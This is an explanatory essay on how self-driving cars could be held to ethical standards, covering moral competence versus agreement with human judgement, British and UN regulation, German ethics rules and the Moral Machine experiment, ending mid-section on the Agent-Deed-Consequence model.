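# Ethical standards for self-driving cars: moral reasoning or reliable agreement with human judgement

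## What does it mean to hold a self-driving car to an ethical standard?

A self-driving car has an automated driving system (ADS), the hardware and software that drive it without a human driver. Such cars already work as taxis. In late 2026 the Greek news site Dnews, citing the International Energy Agency, reported that there were about 8,000 worldwide in 20 cities, mainly in the United States and China but also in Dubai and Abu Dhabi (*Ο παγκόσμιος στόλος Robotaxi έφτασε περίπου τα 8.000 οχήματα*).

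Driving involves choices that people judge morally as well as legally, such as how much room to leave a cyclist, or whether to roll towards a crossing where a pedestrian is hesitating. Holding a self-driving car to an ethical standard means requiring it to make such choices acceptably, and having some way to check whether it does. Some people would require the car to recognise and weigh moral reasons, much as a conscientious driver would. Others would require only that its conduct reliably match sound human judgement, whatever process produces it.

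### A cyclist and a solid line

An ordinary traffic situation shows the difficulty. In *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025) presented it to 18 specialists in automated driving, twelve from universities and six from industry. A car is taking a passenger to an important meeting and, at its current speed, will arrive on time in 20 minutes. It catches up with a cyclist riding at half that speed. A solid double yellow line forbids crossing into the opposite lane, and no legal passing place is in sight, but the opposite lane is empty.

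Staying behind the cyclist obeys the law and spares the rider from being passed by a car. It also delays the passenger and the traffic behind, and leaves the cyclist with a car close behind, which three of the experts thought stressful for the rider. Overtaking saves time and ends the pressure on the cyclist, but the car breaks a traffic rule and spends some seconds in the path of any oncoming traffic. Courtesy and safety can therefore each be a reason for either choice. One interviewee favoured waiting because it avoids a risky manoeuvre, while another thought overtaking was safer because waiting disrupts traffic. The law also varies by country. A British interviewee said that drivers in the UK may overtake a cyclist travelling below 10 mph.

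Only one of the 18 experts, who had a legal background, said outright that the car should stay behind the cyclist, while several said it should overtake. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because Suryana and colleagues asked what the traffic would do next, and the experts volunteered their opinions about what the car should do. Five experts also described a human driver taking over to get past the cyclist. A robotaxi has nobody at the wheel, so its software has to decide whether to overtake.

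An automated driving system (ADS) needs an answer about crossing a solid line to pass a cyclist before the car sets out. A human driver looks at the road and decides for one car, but an ADS, as Suryana and colleagues point out, carries the same trade-off into every vehicle that runs it. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, now sells more than 500,000 rides a week, according to Infobae's *Waymo permitirá que adolescentes de 13 a 17 años viajen solos* (2026). If one ride in a thousand met a cyclist on such a road (an invented figure, for scale), the question would come up 500 times a week. Engineers may write their answer as a rule, or they may train a network on recordings of human driving, in which case their choice of recordings and training objective determines the answer. They cannot leave the question open, because a car without a rule about solid lines will still do something when it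 reaches one.

The cyclist case is a low-stakes scenario, meaning an everyday traffic choice, such as yielding or overtaking, in which no one is expected to die. Much of the earlier writing on the ethics of self-driving cars dealt with crash dilemmas, in which every available action seriously harms someone. These dilemmas are modeled on the trolley problem, which asks whether to divert a runaway tram so that it kills one person rather than five. The Moral Machine experiment presented similar choices to the public in a very large online survey. Critics objected that a car on a routine trip will hardly ever face such a choice. The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich drew attention to more common situations, such as approaching a crosswalk with poor visibility, where slowing down protects pedestrians but delays everyone else. Researchers have since turned increasingly to such situations, though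 crash dilemmas are still discussed.

These duller cases are moral ones because people's interests conflict in them. Danger alone does not make a case moral. When another vehicle cuts in sharply, everyone involved gains if the car brakes well, so Suryana and colleagues call such emergencies "ethically straightforward". The UN's benchmark of the careful and competent driver mostly provides a standard for emergencies like these. It helps little with the cyclist, where someone loses a little whatever the car does.

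### Competence and performance

Two cars might both wait behind the cyclist, and someone watching from the pavement could not tell them apart, even though their software reaches the decision differently. In one car, the only relevant instruction is a rule against crossing solid lines. The other car's software weighs the risk to the cyclist, the delay to the passenger and the importance of obeying the law, and on this road those factors favour waiting.

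The linguist Noam Chomsky's distinction between competence and performance fits this case. Competence is a speaker's knowledge of a language, and performance is the speaker's use of it on a particular occasion. A tired speaker can garble sentences without having forgotten any grammar, and a tourist with a phrasebook can say a faultless sentence in a language she does not know. Haas, Bridgers and colleagues applied the distinction to morality in a 2026 paper in *Nature* on large language models, the systems behind chatbots. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) discusses this use of the distinction.

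Moral performance is conduct or verdicts that people find morally acceptable, whatever produced them. Moral competence is the capacity to identify the morally relevant features of a situation, weigh them, and act on them for appropriate reasons. We readily infer competence from performance in people, because someone who has treated others well for years usually understands what she is doing. Freire and colleagues argue that this inference is unsafe with language models, whose good answers may reproduce patterns in the training text. Haas and colleagues call this the facsimile problem. The same doubt applies to a network trained on recordings of human driving, which may leave cyclists plenty of room only because the recorded drivers did.

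Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, define moral competence less strictly, as the ability to act in accordance with moral principles. By that definition, the car with the single rule might well count as competent, and we would lose the distinction between the two waiting cars. That alone is reason enough to keep the stricter definition.

Even the strict definition of competence excludes moral agency and moral status, which Freire and colleagues treat separately. Moral agency includes bearing responsibility for one's actions, and moral status concerns whether a thing can be harmed or otherwise deserves moral consideration. Freire and colleagues also place acting for moral reasons under agency. For a car, whose judgements matter only through its driving, it makes more sense to count this as competence. One can ask whether an ADS gives proper weight to a cyclist's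 safety without deciding whether anyone could blame or wrong the car.

The philosopher James Moor approached the matter from the side of design. Formosa and Ryan, in *Making Moral Machines*, set out his four kinds of machine, which run from the kettle to the person:

- An ethical impact agent is any machine whose working can have ethically significant consequences. A kettle that can burn a hand is one.
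- An implicit ethical agent behaves well because its designers built it to, without representing any ethical principle. A cash machine pays out the right sum. It acts in accordance with honesty, though nothing in its program stands for honesty.
- An explicit ethical agent represents ethical considerations and works out from them what to do, rather as a chess program represents the board and the legal moves and calculates a good one.
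- A full ethical agent has consciousness, intentionality and free will in addition. Formosa and Ryan largely set this kind aside, since machine consciousness, if it is possible at all, does not appear to them to be imminent.

For cars, the important distinction is between implicit and explicit agents. In Moor's terms, an explicit agent acts "from ethics", while an implicit one merely acts according to ethics. Of the two cars behind the cyclist, the one with the single rule is an implicit agent. The one that weighs risk, delay and law is an explicit agent, provided that its software represents those quantities as morally important and not just as terms in a formula for a smooth ride.

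The list does not rank machines by how well they behave. Formosa and Ryan's example of an explicit agent is a car that, when a crash is inevitable, counts the pedestrians in each lane and swerves into the lane with fewer, on the principle that maximising total happiness is right. They think engineers could probably build a very simple version today, and they call its judgement simplistic. The car represents ethics explicitly but gets most of it wrong, or at least leaves most of it out, because it considers only the number of pedestrians. Moral competence in the strict sense requires taking account of the other relevant factors too.

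The line is also blurred where engineers currently most need it to be clear. Formosa and Ryan accept that a neural network trained on ethical data could count as an explicit agent, and they concede there may be marginal cases. Suppose a driving network has learned from recordings to leave more room around children than around adults. Nobody could tell from its driving whether it represents children's vulnerability or has merely picked up a habit.

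### Three things called consistency

The alternative to demanding competence is to require only that the car's conduct reliably match sound human judgement, however the car reasons. This may be called the consistency standard, although "consistency" is used for three different properties.

Agreement is how often the car does what a specified group of people judges to be right. The group has to be specified because experts, cyclists and taxi passengers may want different things from the same car. Self-consistency means the car treats morally similar cases the same way across situations and software versions. Stability over time means a car that met the standard when tested still meets it later, for example after a year of new roads, new laws and several software updates.

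A car that never crosses a solid line treats all cyclists alike, so it is fully self-consistent. But it would agree poorly with the experts in Suryana and colleagues' study who wanted it to overtake.

A car can also agree with human judgement in most cases and still treat like cases differently. Suppose a panel judges a thousand overtaking scenes, and the car does what the panel wants in 950 of them. Suppose too that in the other 50 the car passed too close, and that all 50 cyclists were wearing dark jackets, while riders in bright ones got enough space. The 95 per cent agreement rate would conceal this difference in treatment. Something similar happens in language models. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* reports that, when models were given scenarios from the Moral Machine, very subtle changes to how the prompts labelled things were enough to change the models' apparent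 moral preferences. Those models were answering written questions, so the result doesn't show how any particular car would behave. But testers can use the same method on a car by changing a detail that has no moral weight and checking whether the driving changes.

Stability can fail even when the software doesn't change. Suppose a car satisfies its panel in spring by waiting behind every cyclist. In summer the legislature permits drivers to cross a solid line to pass a slow bicycle, and the panel changes its opinion to match. The car still waits behind every cyclist, so it is self-consistent but no longer agrees with the panel. A software update can also make stability fail, and then self-consistency usually fails too, because the old and new versions treat the same cyclist differently. A car can also be stable and bad, for example by passing cyclists too closely every day for years.

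Waymo's recent history shows that improvements can be hard to sustain. According to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, the company recalled nearly 3,900 robotaxis in June 2026 because their software had failed to recognise ramp closures and construction zones. In November the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways after three of its cars had entered an active construction closure near Burlingame and another had tried to pass highway patrol units that were slowing traffic. The department noted that Waymo had already taken corrective action for similar incidents in May. These look like failures to recognise or respond to a hazard rather than failures of moral judgement, and the news report does not establish whether the corrections stopped working or had never covered such sites. Either way,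 a favourable assessment of the cars in summer would not have been a reliable predictor of how they drove by November.

### The two positions

People who ask for moral competence hold that a car should do the right thing because its software has identified what matters and weighed it. They do not accept good verdicts on a set of test cases as enough, since a system may have reached those verdicts in a way that fails elsewhere. The general view comes from work on language models. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar criticise existing evaluations for looking mainly at whether a model matches human judgements, which may miss the reasoning that real use requires. In the *Nature* paper, as quoted by the University of Alabama at Birmingham (UAB), where one of its co-authors works, Haas and colleagues write that proof of competence "is likely to be the best evidence for reliable moral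 performance at scale". They add that showing how and why a system responds as it does would help public trust. People who hold this view would want a self-driving car to decide whether to wait behind the cyclist or pass by weighing the cyclist's safety, the law and the passenger's time, and to adjust its decision when one of these changes.

People who favour the consistency standard judge a car by its conduct. On their view, a car meets the standard if it reliably waits and passes where a sound judge would, even if nothing in its software corresponds to a moral reason. A cyclist cares how much room the car leaves and whether the next car will leave as much, while how the software arrived at the distance is a matter for its engineers. Observers can measure conduct, on this view, but can only guess at reasons. The standard is still demanding because it requires all three kinds of consistency.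 The car must match sound judgement, which may differ from what the average driver does, and it must do so across like cases and over time. Aimee van Wynsberghe and Scott Robbins take a related position in the wider debate about moral machines. Formosa and Ryan interpret their focus on safety as a case for building only implicit ethical agents. Safety is a narrower aim than agreement with sound judgement, but the attitude to inner workings is much the same.

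## Which standards have regulators and experts proposed?

Regulators have mostly set standards for how a self-driving car drives and left its manufacturer to decide how it reasons. Some regulators compare the car's conduct with a good human driver's, while others count deaths and injuries across a whole fleet. Britain is a useful place to begin because its government has weighed several standards in public and explained its choice.

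### The British Act

Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the Secretary of State for Transport decides whether a car may drive itself on British roads. The car must be able to travel autonomously and do so "safely", meaning to an acceptably safe standard, and "legally", meaning with an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction.

The Act also requires the Secretary of State to write a Statement of Safety Principles to guide these decisions. The principles must aim to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and to make British roads safer than they would be without those vehicles. The first aim is more demanding because today's traffic includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. A fleet could make the roads safer on average and still drive worse than a careful person in many situations.

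"Careful and competent" comes from the law on human drivers. The Department for Transport's *Public perceptions on the safety of automated vehicles* (2026) describes it as the legal benchmark for whether a person is driving safely. Under the Road Traffic Act 1988, driving is careless if it falls below what one would expect of a competent and careful driver, and it can be dangerous if it falls far below. "Competent" here means skilled at driving, not morally competent. To decide whether driving was careless, a court compares it with what it believes a good driver would have done. The court does not have to establish what the driver was thinking. In this respect, the long-standing British benchmark resembles the consistency standard.

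Before the Act, the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, which advise on law reform, spent four years reviewing the subject. The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), the consultation paper on the draft principles, sets out the three standards that they considered:

- **As safe as a competent and careful human driver.** This standard concerns conduct. A car that squeezes past a cyclist falls short of it even if nobody is hurt.
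- **As safe as a human driver who does not cause a fault accident.** This one concerns outcomes and blame. The close pass would matter only if it led to a crash that was the car's fault.
- **Overall, safer than the average human driver.** Here only the total counts. A fleet could injure more cyclists than human drivers do and still meet the standard, provided that other people gained enough.

Everyone who responded to the Law Commissions agreed that self-driving cars should be safer than human drivers in general, but they disagreed beyond that. So in January 2022 the commissions recommended that ministers choose and publish a standard. The government then in office proposed "competent and careful" as the standard. Of those who responded to this proposal, 56 per cent supported it and 39 per cent opposed it.

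### The ten draft principles

The department published its draft statement on 17 June 2026. According to the draft, self-driving vehicles should:

1. obey traffic law and the Highway Code, Britain's official guide to the rules of the road;
2. keep control at all times, including when conditions change suddenly;
3. predict, detect and respond to hazards proactively;
4. adapt their driving to the road and the weather;
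5. behave predictably and signal their intentions clearly;
6. improve road safety for all, without a disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users;
7. interact safely with everyone on the road, and be considerate around those most at risk, including cyclists, children and disabled people;
8. interact safely with the emergency services and follow their instructions;
9. drive themselves only within the limits of their design, with a strategy for situations that might exceed those limits;
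10. suit the territory where they operate.

Most of these principles describe conduct, but the sixth adds a condition about outcomes. It rules out a fleet that makes roads safer overall but more dangerous for cyclists. The tenth also affects cars that learn from recordings of human driving. If a company relies on data from human drivers to show that its car is safe, the data should come from comparable places and from British drivers who are unimpaired, undistracted and law-abiding.

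The department has not ranked the ten principles, and they can conflict. For the cyclist on the road with the solid line, obeying the Highway Code means waiting, unless the cyclist is slow enough for the British exception to apply. Being considerate might mean staying well back, or passing with a wide margin so that the rider no longer has a car behind. An engineer could not tell from the principles which the department would prefer.

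These principles are still in draft. The consultation on them closed on 9 September 2026, and the government may change the wording in its response. Ministers must then lay a draft before Parliament, which must approve it before it takes effect. The department expects the wider regulatory framework to be in place in the second half of 2027.

### Why behaviours, and why not a higher standard

Some people wanted the British government to set a numerical safety standard, such as a fixed percentage fewer collisions than human drivers have, or performance matching the safest few per cent of them. The government declined, mainly for lack of data. Britain has no self-driving cars in service at scale, and small trials cannot cover enough miles for a statistically sound result. Risk also varies between types of road, and some police forces have had trouble recording collisions reliably, which makes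 local comparisons doubtful. Collision figures are also available only after the cars are on the road, too late to help officials decide whether to allow them.

So the department chose behaviours that it can test beforehand. It reasons that if each vehicle behaves as careful and competent drivers do, the vehicles together will be as safe as those drivers, and the roads will become safer. That inference is plausible but not certain. Human drivers vary, so they don't all make the same mistakes. An ADS may vary much less, as a few respondents to an earlier call for evidence warned, and so may be consistently wrong in certain scenarios. A model of car could behave well in every situation that the examiners thought of and still have a rare fault that all cars of that model share.

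The Act would have allowed a standard higher than careful and competent driving. A companion document with the same title, the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), summarises the 80 responses to that earlier call for evidence. Quite a few respondents wanted a higher standard. They argued that careful and competent driving is not a high standard even for people, that adopting it implies accepting the present number of deaths, and that a machine that sees in all directions and never gets tired should do better. The consultancy DG Cities had also found that a higher standard could significantly increase public support.

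The department rejected a higher standard because nobody had defined one in measurable terms, and many of the proposed behaviours, such as obeying traffic rules, were already expected of a careful and competent driver. It also said a higher standard would go beyond the UN's rules, slow down approvals and delay any safety benefits. One respondent added that overcautious cars might provoke human drivers into aggression.

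The argument about definition is weaker than it looks, because "careful and competent" has no agreed definition either. The argument about delay is better, but its strength depends on how much safer the cars are. Of the 80 respondents, 65 were organisations, so they were not a cross-section of the public. The organisations included eleven safety and road-user groups, nine insurers and seven vehicle developers or manufacturers, but no university and no disability group.

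### Explainability

Explainability here means that someone can find out why the car acted as it did. It is the part of the debate that comes closest to judging the car's reasoning. The department left it out of the principles because it considers explainability, like resistance to cyberattack, better dealt with elsewhere in the regulatory framework.

Of the 61 respondents to the call for evidence who answered the question about excluded principles, 61 per cent agreed with the department's approach and 26 per cent disagreed, although the question also covered cyber resilience and the ability to drive without human monitoring. Supporters of including explainability argued that people will not trust a car whose actions they cannot understand. They also thought that leaving explainability out could weaken ethical oversight of safety decisions and make it harder to ensure that the cars treat people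 fairly.

The point about fairness is the most serious. Inspectors may notice that a car gives less room to cyclists in dark jackets, but they need to know the cause to tell whether the pattern will recur elsewhere. They can use a principle about conduct to condemn the close passes, but it doesn't help them find the cause.

### What the public made of "careful and competent"

The Department for Transport also commissioned six workshops, described in its *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (2026). Eighty-four people took part in Leicester, Stirling and the Norfolk village of Acle, with drivers and non-drivers in separate groups. They questioned an expert, looked at casualty figures and discussed traffic scenarios.

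Many participants found the phrase vague. One called it "quite woolly", and a driver in Stirling complained of hearing 15 different opinions about its meaning. Estimates of the share of drivers who meet the standard ranged from 5 per cent to half. Most of the drivers thought that the majority of British drivers met it, but none of the non-drivers in Leicester thought so. This may be because people who walk or cycle notice different things about how others drive.

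The share of participants who said that "careful and competent" was a reasonable benchmark for self-driving cars rose from 37.9 per cent before the sessions to 72.6 per cent afterwards, while the share who were unsure fell from 44.8 to 16.7 per cent. But the organisers had shown them a graph that placed careful and competent driving well above the average, and participants accepted the benchmark only once they understood it that way. The researchers acknowledge that the phrase might have won less support without the graph. The sample was also small and unrepresentative, so the figures show how an explanation affected these participants but are weak evidence of national opinion.

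People described good driving as behaviour, such as anticipating hazards and leaving space, and seldom mentioned collision rates. A trip without incident was not enough for them if the driver broke rules on the way. Some drivers in Leicester wanted "considerate" added to "careful and competent", and they expected a self-driving car to be able to "manage moral decisions". Others spoke of common sense and intuition, which are much harder to write into a regulation.

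They also disagreed about when a self-driving car should break the rules of the road, which is what makes the cyclist case difficult. Rural drivers wanted the car to cross road markings where a safe manoeuvre required it, while rural non-drivers wanted it to follow the Highway Code strictly, except when breaking the law would avoid an accident.

Thirty-five of the 84 said the evidence they would trust most to show that a car was safe was independent certification or audits. Only six chose a clear explanation of how the system works and handles risk. This gives some support for the department's position on explainability, but people could pick only one answer, and an auditor might well need such an explanation.

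### The UN regulation

The UN's standard uses the same human benchmark. Its draft regulation on automated driving systems, as the Department for Transport quotes it, calls for a system that is no less safe than "a competent and careful human driver". The World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, part of the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), approved the draft in June 2026. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) lists Britain, the European Union, China, Japan, Canada and the United States among its supporters.

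The manufacturer must run an audited safety management system covering the whole life of the automated driving system (ADS), show that its simulations and other test environments are credible, and demonstrate that the ADS poses no unreasonable risk. Once the cars are in service, it must monitor and report on their performance. Each vehicle must carry a recorder for safety-relevant data.

The safety case is central. The law firm Sidley describes it in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough to go on the market. A manufacturer might claim that its car overtakes cyclists safely on country roads. It would argue that the car always keeps a certain distance at a given speed, and offer simulations, track tests and road records as evidence. The approval authority would then examine whether the evidence supports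 the claim, but the manufacturer would have chosen the distance itself unless traffic law sets it.

This approach is deliberate. GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) records that the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group told the forum that the regulations rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict pass/fail tests. A fixed list of tests would be easier to enforce, but manufacturers could design their cars to pass those particular tests. Without a fixed list, the phrase "competent and careful" is open to interpretation. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026), Britain proposed in May 2026 that manufacturers should explain how they define and apply the phrase. They might compare the car with a model of a reference driver or, as the British draft does, use a set of behaviours.

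The forum voted to adopt the regulation in June, and UN News expected it to enter into force in about a month, but the formal timetable is slower. In a treaty notice dated 30 July 2026, the United Nations (2026) gave the countries that belong to the underlying agreement six months to object. If no more than a fifth of them do, the regulation becomes law for the rest at the end of January 2027, except in countries that give notice that they will not yet apply it. The motoring federation FIA welcomed the vote, but its advocacy director said in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* that the rules were the beginning of an evolving framework and not a definitive validation of the technology.

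### Germany, the European Union and ISO

Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving, appointed by the transport minister, issued 20 rules in 2017 that address whom a car may endanger when a crash is unavoidable. Neither the British draft nor the "competent and careful" clause covers this question. The German rules put human life above animals and property. In an unavoidable accident, they prohibit any distinction between people by personal features such as age, sex or physical condition. They also forbid setting one victim off against another, though they accept that general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable.

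For true dilemmas, such as a choice between one human life and another, the commission declined to write a rule. It held that the right decision depends on the situation, including the unpredictable behaviour of the people in it, so nobody can standardise it in advance or program it in a way that is beyond ethical question. Similarly, under German law, a driver who kills one person in an emergency to save several acts unlawfully but is not necessarily culpable, and a court can consider the circumstances afterwards. The commission did not think that software could replace a responsible driver's judgement in such a case, and it came close to saying that a car cannot have the moral competence the decision would need.

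The commission also said that authorities should license automated driving only if it promises to do less harm than human driving, which it called a positive balance of risks. Its report was advisory, but part of it became law in 2021, when Germany's Road Traffic Act began requiring autonomous vehicles to give human life the highest priority and not to weigh lives by personal features. The European Commission included a similar ban on weighing lives in its 2022 rules for approving fully automated vehicles.

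In *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2020), a group of independent experts advising the European Commission doubted that regulators could prescribe exactly what a car should do in an unavoidable crash. They looked instead at how its ordinary driving distributes risk. For example, a car that keeps to one side of its lane may protect a cyclist a little but bring its passengers a little closer to a lorry. Over millions of journeys, such small choices help determine who gets hurt. The experts argued that a car's behaviour in a dilemma can be acceptable if it follows from a fair distribution of risk in everyday driving. They also said that no group of road users should face more risk from self-driving cars than from conventional ones, which may require the cars to behave differently around vulnerable people.

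This is a standard for outcomes, and it covers the low-stakes scenarios that the German rules on dilemmas omit. The group also asked for algorithmic decisions that people can understand and challenge, which the British draft principles do not call for. Its 20 recommendations are not legally binding.

ISO 39003, which the International Organization for Standardization published in 2023, offers guidance on ethical considerations in the safety of autonomous vehicles. It covers what manufacturers should consider when designing how a car makes decisions, but does not specify what the car should decide or which technical method it should use. It deals with moral reasoning more than the other documents do, but the reasoning is done by the people who design the car. Manufacturers follow it voluntarily unless a law or contract requires them to.

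### The United States

American car manufacturers certify their own models as meeting federal safety standards and do not need the federal government's approval before selling them. The standards deal mainly with equipment such as brakes and lights, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can require a recall if it finds a defect. The UN forum produced a second text, a global technical regulation, for countries like the United States that do not require prior approval. Like the first, it requires a safety management system, a safety case and monitoring after deployment.

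American officials helped to write the draft global technical regulation and said in January 2026 that they were proud of the work. NHTSA then invited public comment on the draft in its *Notice and Request for Comment*, both to inform the US position and to consider how the text might relate to future domestic rules. A US vote for the regulation would not make it American law, because a country that votes for a global technical regulation must still put it through its own rule-making process and may then decide not to adopt it.

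### Conduct, and who makes the value choices

| Standard | What it judges | Human benchmark | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated Vehicles Act 2024 (Britain) | Conduct, and the overall safety of the roads | Careful and competent driver | Binding statute; full framework due in the second half of 2027 |
| Draft Statement of Safety Principles (Britain) | Conduct, with a limit on added risk to any group | Careful and competent driver | Draft; needs Parliament's approval |
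| UN regulation on automated driving systems | Conduct, and the manufacturer's safety case and management | Competent and careful driver | Approved by the forum in June 2026; objection period runs to late January 2027 |
| German Ethics Commission (2017) | Programming for crashes, and total harm | Human driving in general | Advisory; some rules in German law since 2021 |
| EU expert group (2020) | Distribution of risk, and explainability | Conventional driving | None |
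| ISO 39003 (2023) | The manufacturer's design process | None | Voluntary |
| US federal safety standards | Mainly equipment | None for driving decisions | Binding; UN global text needs a domestic decision |

The documents that aim to govern everyday driving mostly set standards for how a car behaves, for practical reasons. An examiner can watch a car wait behind a cyclist, and can apply the same test whether engineers wrote the car's rules by hand or trained a network on recordings. It is much harder to find out whether the network gives the cyclist's safety its proper weight. Courts and driving examiners also judge human drivers largely by how they drive, so regulators can borrow that benchmark.

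Judging a self-driving car's conduct requires a description of good conduct, and the proposed descriptions are vague. Terms such as "considerate", "disproportionate" and "unreasonable risk" don't specify how much delay to a passenger justifies how much discomfort to a cyclist. If the regulator does not decide this, the manufacturer will, perhaps without noticing. Britain has proposed that manufacturers explain how they determine what a competent and careful driver would do, which presupposes that manufacturers will make that decision. Participants in the British workshops firmly opposed letting companies set their own standards.

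The law is also most specific about the rarest cases. German and EU rules forbid a car to weigh lives by age in a crash dilemma, but none of the standards in the table specifies how long a car should wait behind a cyclist before it may cross the line to pass.

Connected Automated Driving's *How to deliver safe, ethical, equitable road use with automated vehicles* (2023) describes Nick Reed's proposal for "ethical goal functions", which would state what society expects of the cars' behaviour. Reed is a road-safety researcher who served on the EU expert group and later co-wrote the report on the British workshops. Under his proposal, regulators would govern the functions after deliberation with the communities that the cars affect. He does not think that the cars' AI systems could derive such principles themselves. The proposal would leave the value choices to the public, but people would still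 have to agree on them, and rural drivers and non-drivers in Norfolk did not agree even about road markings.

Regulators keep some control even without a scheme like Reed's. An approval authority can reject a safety case if it objects to the trade-offs in it, and monitoring may reveal that a car regularly drives too close to cyclists. But the authority can object before anyone is hurt only if the manufacturer states its trade-offs openly.

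## How do people judge driving morally, and how stable are their judgements?

Anyone who decides how long a car should wait behind a cyclist needs to know what people would think of the decision. Supporters of the consistency standard need this most, because they want cars to agree reliably with human judgement. Supporters of moral competence need it too, because a car that weighs reasons must give each of them some weight, and nobody would call the weights sound if almost everyone thought the resulting driving was wrong. Psychologists have put crash dilemmas to millions of people and, more recently, ordinary traffic scenes to a few hundred.

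### The Moral Machine

The largest body of evidence comes from a website that opened in June 2016. In *The Moral Machine experiment*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) showed visitors to the site a self-driving car that could not avoid killing someone. One group of characters would die if the car stayed on course, and another group would die if it swerved. Visitors saw a drawing of each outcome and clicked on the one they preferred.

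Each session had 13 dilemmas. Twelve tested six characteristics, two dilemmas each: species (people or pets), number, age, sex, fitness and social status. The other was entirely random. The site also randomly varied which group the car would spare if it did nothing, whether a group was inside the car or on the road, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. In total, 2.3 million people from 233 countries and territories made nearly 40 million decisions.

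Every picture mixed several of these considerations. Awad and colleagues separated them using the average marginal component effect, which is the change in a character's chance of survival when one attribute changes, averaged over everything else in the scene.

Suppose, for example, that 200 people choose between sparing a child and sparing an elderly man. In 100 cases the child is crossing legally, and 90 people spare the child. In the other 100 the child is crossing against the signal, and 60 people spare the child. Overall, the child survives in 150 of the 200 cases and the man in 50, so the effect of being young is 0.75 minus 0.25, or 0.50. The real figure for age was 0.49. Because one side always dies, this means people spared the young about three times in four.

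The average of 0.50 doesn't show how heavily the child's chances in the example depend on the signal. It also doesn't show whether three-quarters of people always spare the child, which would mean that people disagree with each other, or everyone does so three times in four, which would mean that each person is undecided.

Visitors most strongly preferred to spare people over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. They also tended to spare women, fit people and people of high status, though less strongly, and they had weak preferences for sparing pedestrians over passengers and for staying on course. Among the nearly half a million visitors who gave details about themselves, age, sex, education, income, politics and religion made little difference to these preferences and reversed none of them.

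Nationality mattered more. Awad and colleagues compared the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents and found three clusters. The Western cluster contained North America and much of Europe, the Eastern cluster included Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and the Southern cluster consisted mainly of Latin America, plus France and some former French territories. The preference for sparing the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster and stronger in the Southern one. Southern respondents also had a stronger preference for sparing women and fit people, and a weaker preference for sparing humans over pets. Respondents in individualistic cultures cared more about the number of lives saved. Those in poorer countries with weaker legal institutions were more forgiving of pedestrians who crossed illegally.

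Germany could not follow all of these preferences without breaking its own ban on distinguishing between victims by age, which conflicts with the preference for sparing the young, one of the three strongest results. Awad and colleagues didn't think public opinion should simply override such a rule, but they warned of a backlash the first time a car sacrificed a child.

The players were volunteers who had found the game online, so they were not a representative sample of their countries' populations. The game also specified exactly who would die, which no real car could predict with certainty. Its most serious weakness was that it offered only two answers.

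### Answers that the Moral Machine left out

Users of the Moral Machine site could not say that the car should ignore age or sex. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, suspected that this had produced the apparent preference for unequal treatment. They put simpler questions to 2,352 people in the United States and Britain. About half had to pick which group the car should save, and their answers closely matched the Moral Machine's. The others could also answer that the car should treat both groups equally. When the choice was between men and women, 87.7 per cent of those who had to pick a group saved the women, but 97.9 per cent of those who could choose equal treatment did so. Equal treatment was the most common answer to every question except whether to save many people or few.

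In a reply printed with Bigman and Gray's comment, the Moral Machine team objected that the first two answers mentioned killing and the third did not. They argued that it would be just as accurate to describe equal treatment as killing children and elderly people indiscriminately, and that fewer people would choose it if it were described that way. Bigman and Gray had also tried a more neutral wording, in which the car decides whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Large majorities still wanted the car to ignore sex (92.6 per cent), fitness (88.8) and status (84.7). But on half of the questions, support for equality was 16 to 27 percentage points lower than with the first wording, and a slight majority preferred to spare people who obeyed the law.

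The Moral Machine team also had unpublished data from 585,531 visitors who had set a slider for each preference after finishing their dilemmas. The midpoint, which meant equal treatment, was the most common setting for sex, fitness and status, although the same people had favoured high-status characters in the illustrated dilemmas. On age, most visitors still leaned towards the young, whereas about 80 per cent of Bigman and Gray's participants had wanted children and elderly people treated equally. Each slider started at a position estimated from the visitor's earlier choices, which may have encouraged people to leave it nearby.

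When people have the option of saying that a car should ignore sex or status, most choose it. Their preferences about age depend on how the question is asked. An engineer therefore can't read the figure of 0.49 as an instruction to favour children. Bigman and Gray ask what would happen if the dilemmas had forced a choice between black and white pedestrians. The totals might well show a racial bias, but that would not mean people want cars to discriminate by race.

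Braking was another missing answer. *Trolleys, crashes, and perception*, a review of this debate, describes a survey whose participants preferred the car to stay in its lane and make an emergency stop by default, whether or not that produced the best result.

### Character, rule and outcome

None of this helps much with the cyclist on the road with the solid line, where nobody is about to die. For everyday driving, the most developed psychological account is the Agent-Deed-Consequence (ADC) model, which Veljko Dubljević and Eric Racine proposed in 2014 as a general theory of moral judgement. According to the model, people evaluate three things and combine them:

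- **Agent:** the driver's character and intentions. A parent hurrying an injured child to hospital makes a better impression than a drunk.
- **Deed:** what the driver does, and in traffic mainly whether it follows the rules.
- **Consequence:** how things turn out, for example with a safe arrival or a dented car.

These correspond to three traditions in moral philosophy. Virtue ethics starts from character, deontology from duties and rules, and consequentialism from outcomes. According to the model, which is about psychology, people draw on all three when they judge, whatever moral theory they officially hold, and judging is easy when the three agree and hard when they conflict. For example, it is hard to judge a drug dealer who drives a bleeding child to hospital with great care if the child dies anyway. Some researchers also want to build the model into driving software, which is a separate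 proposal.

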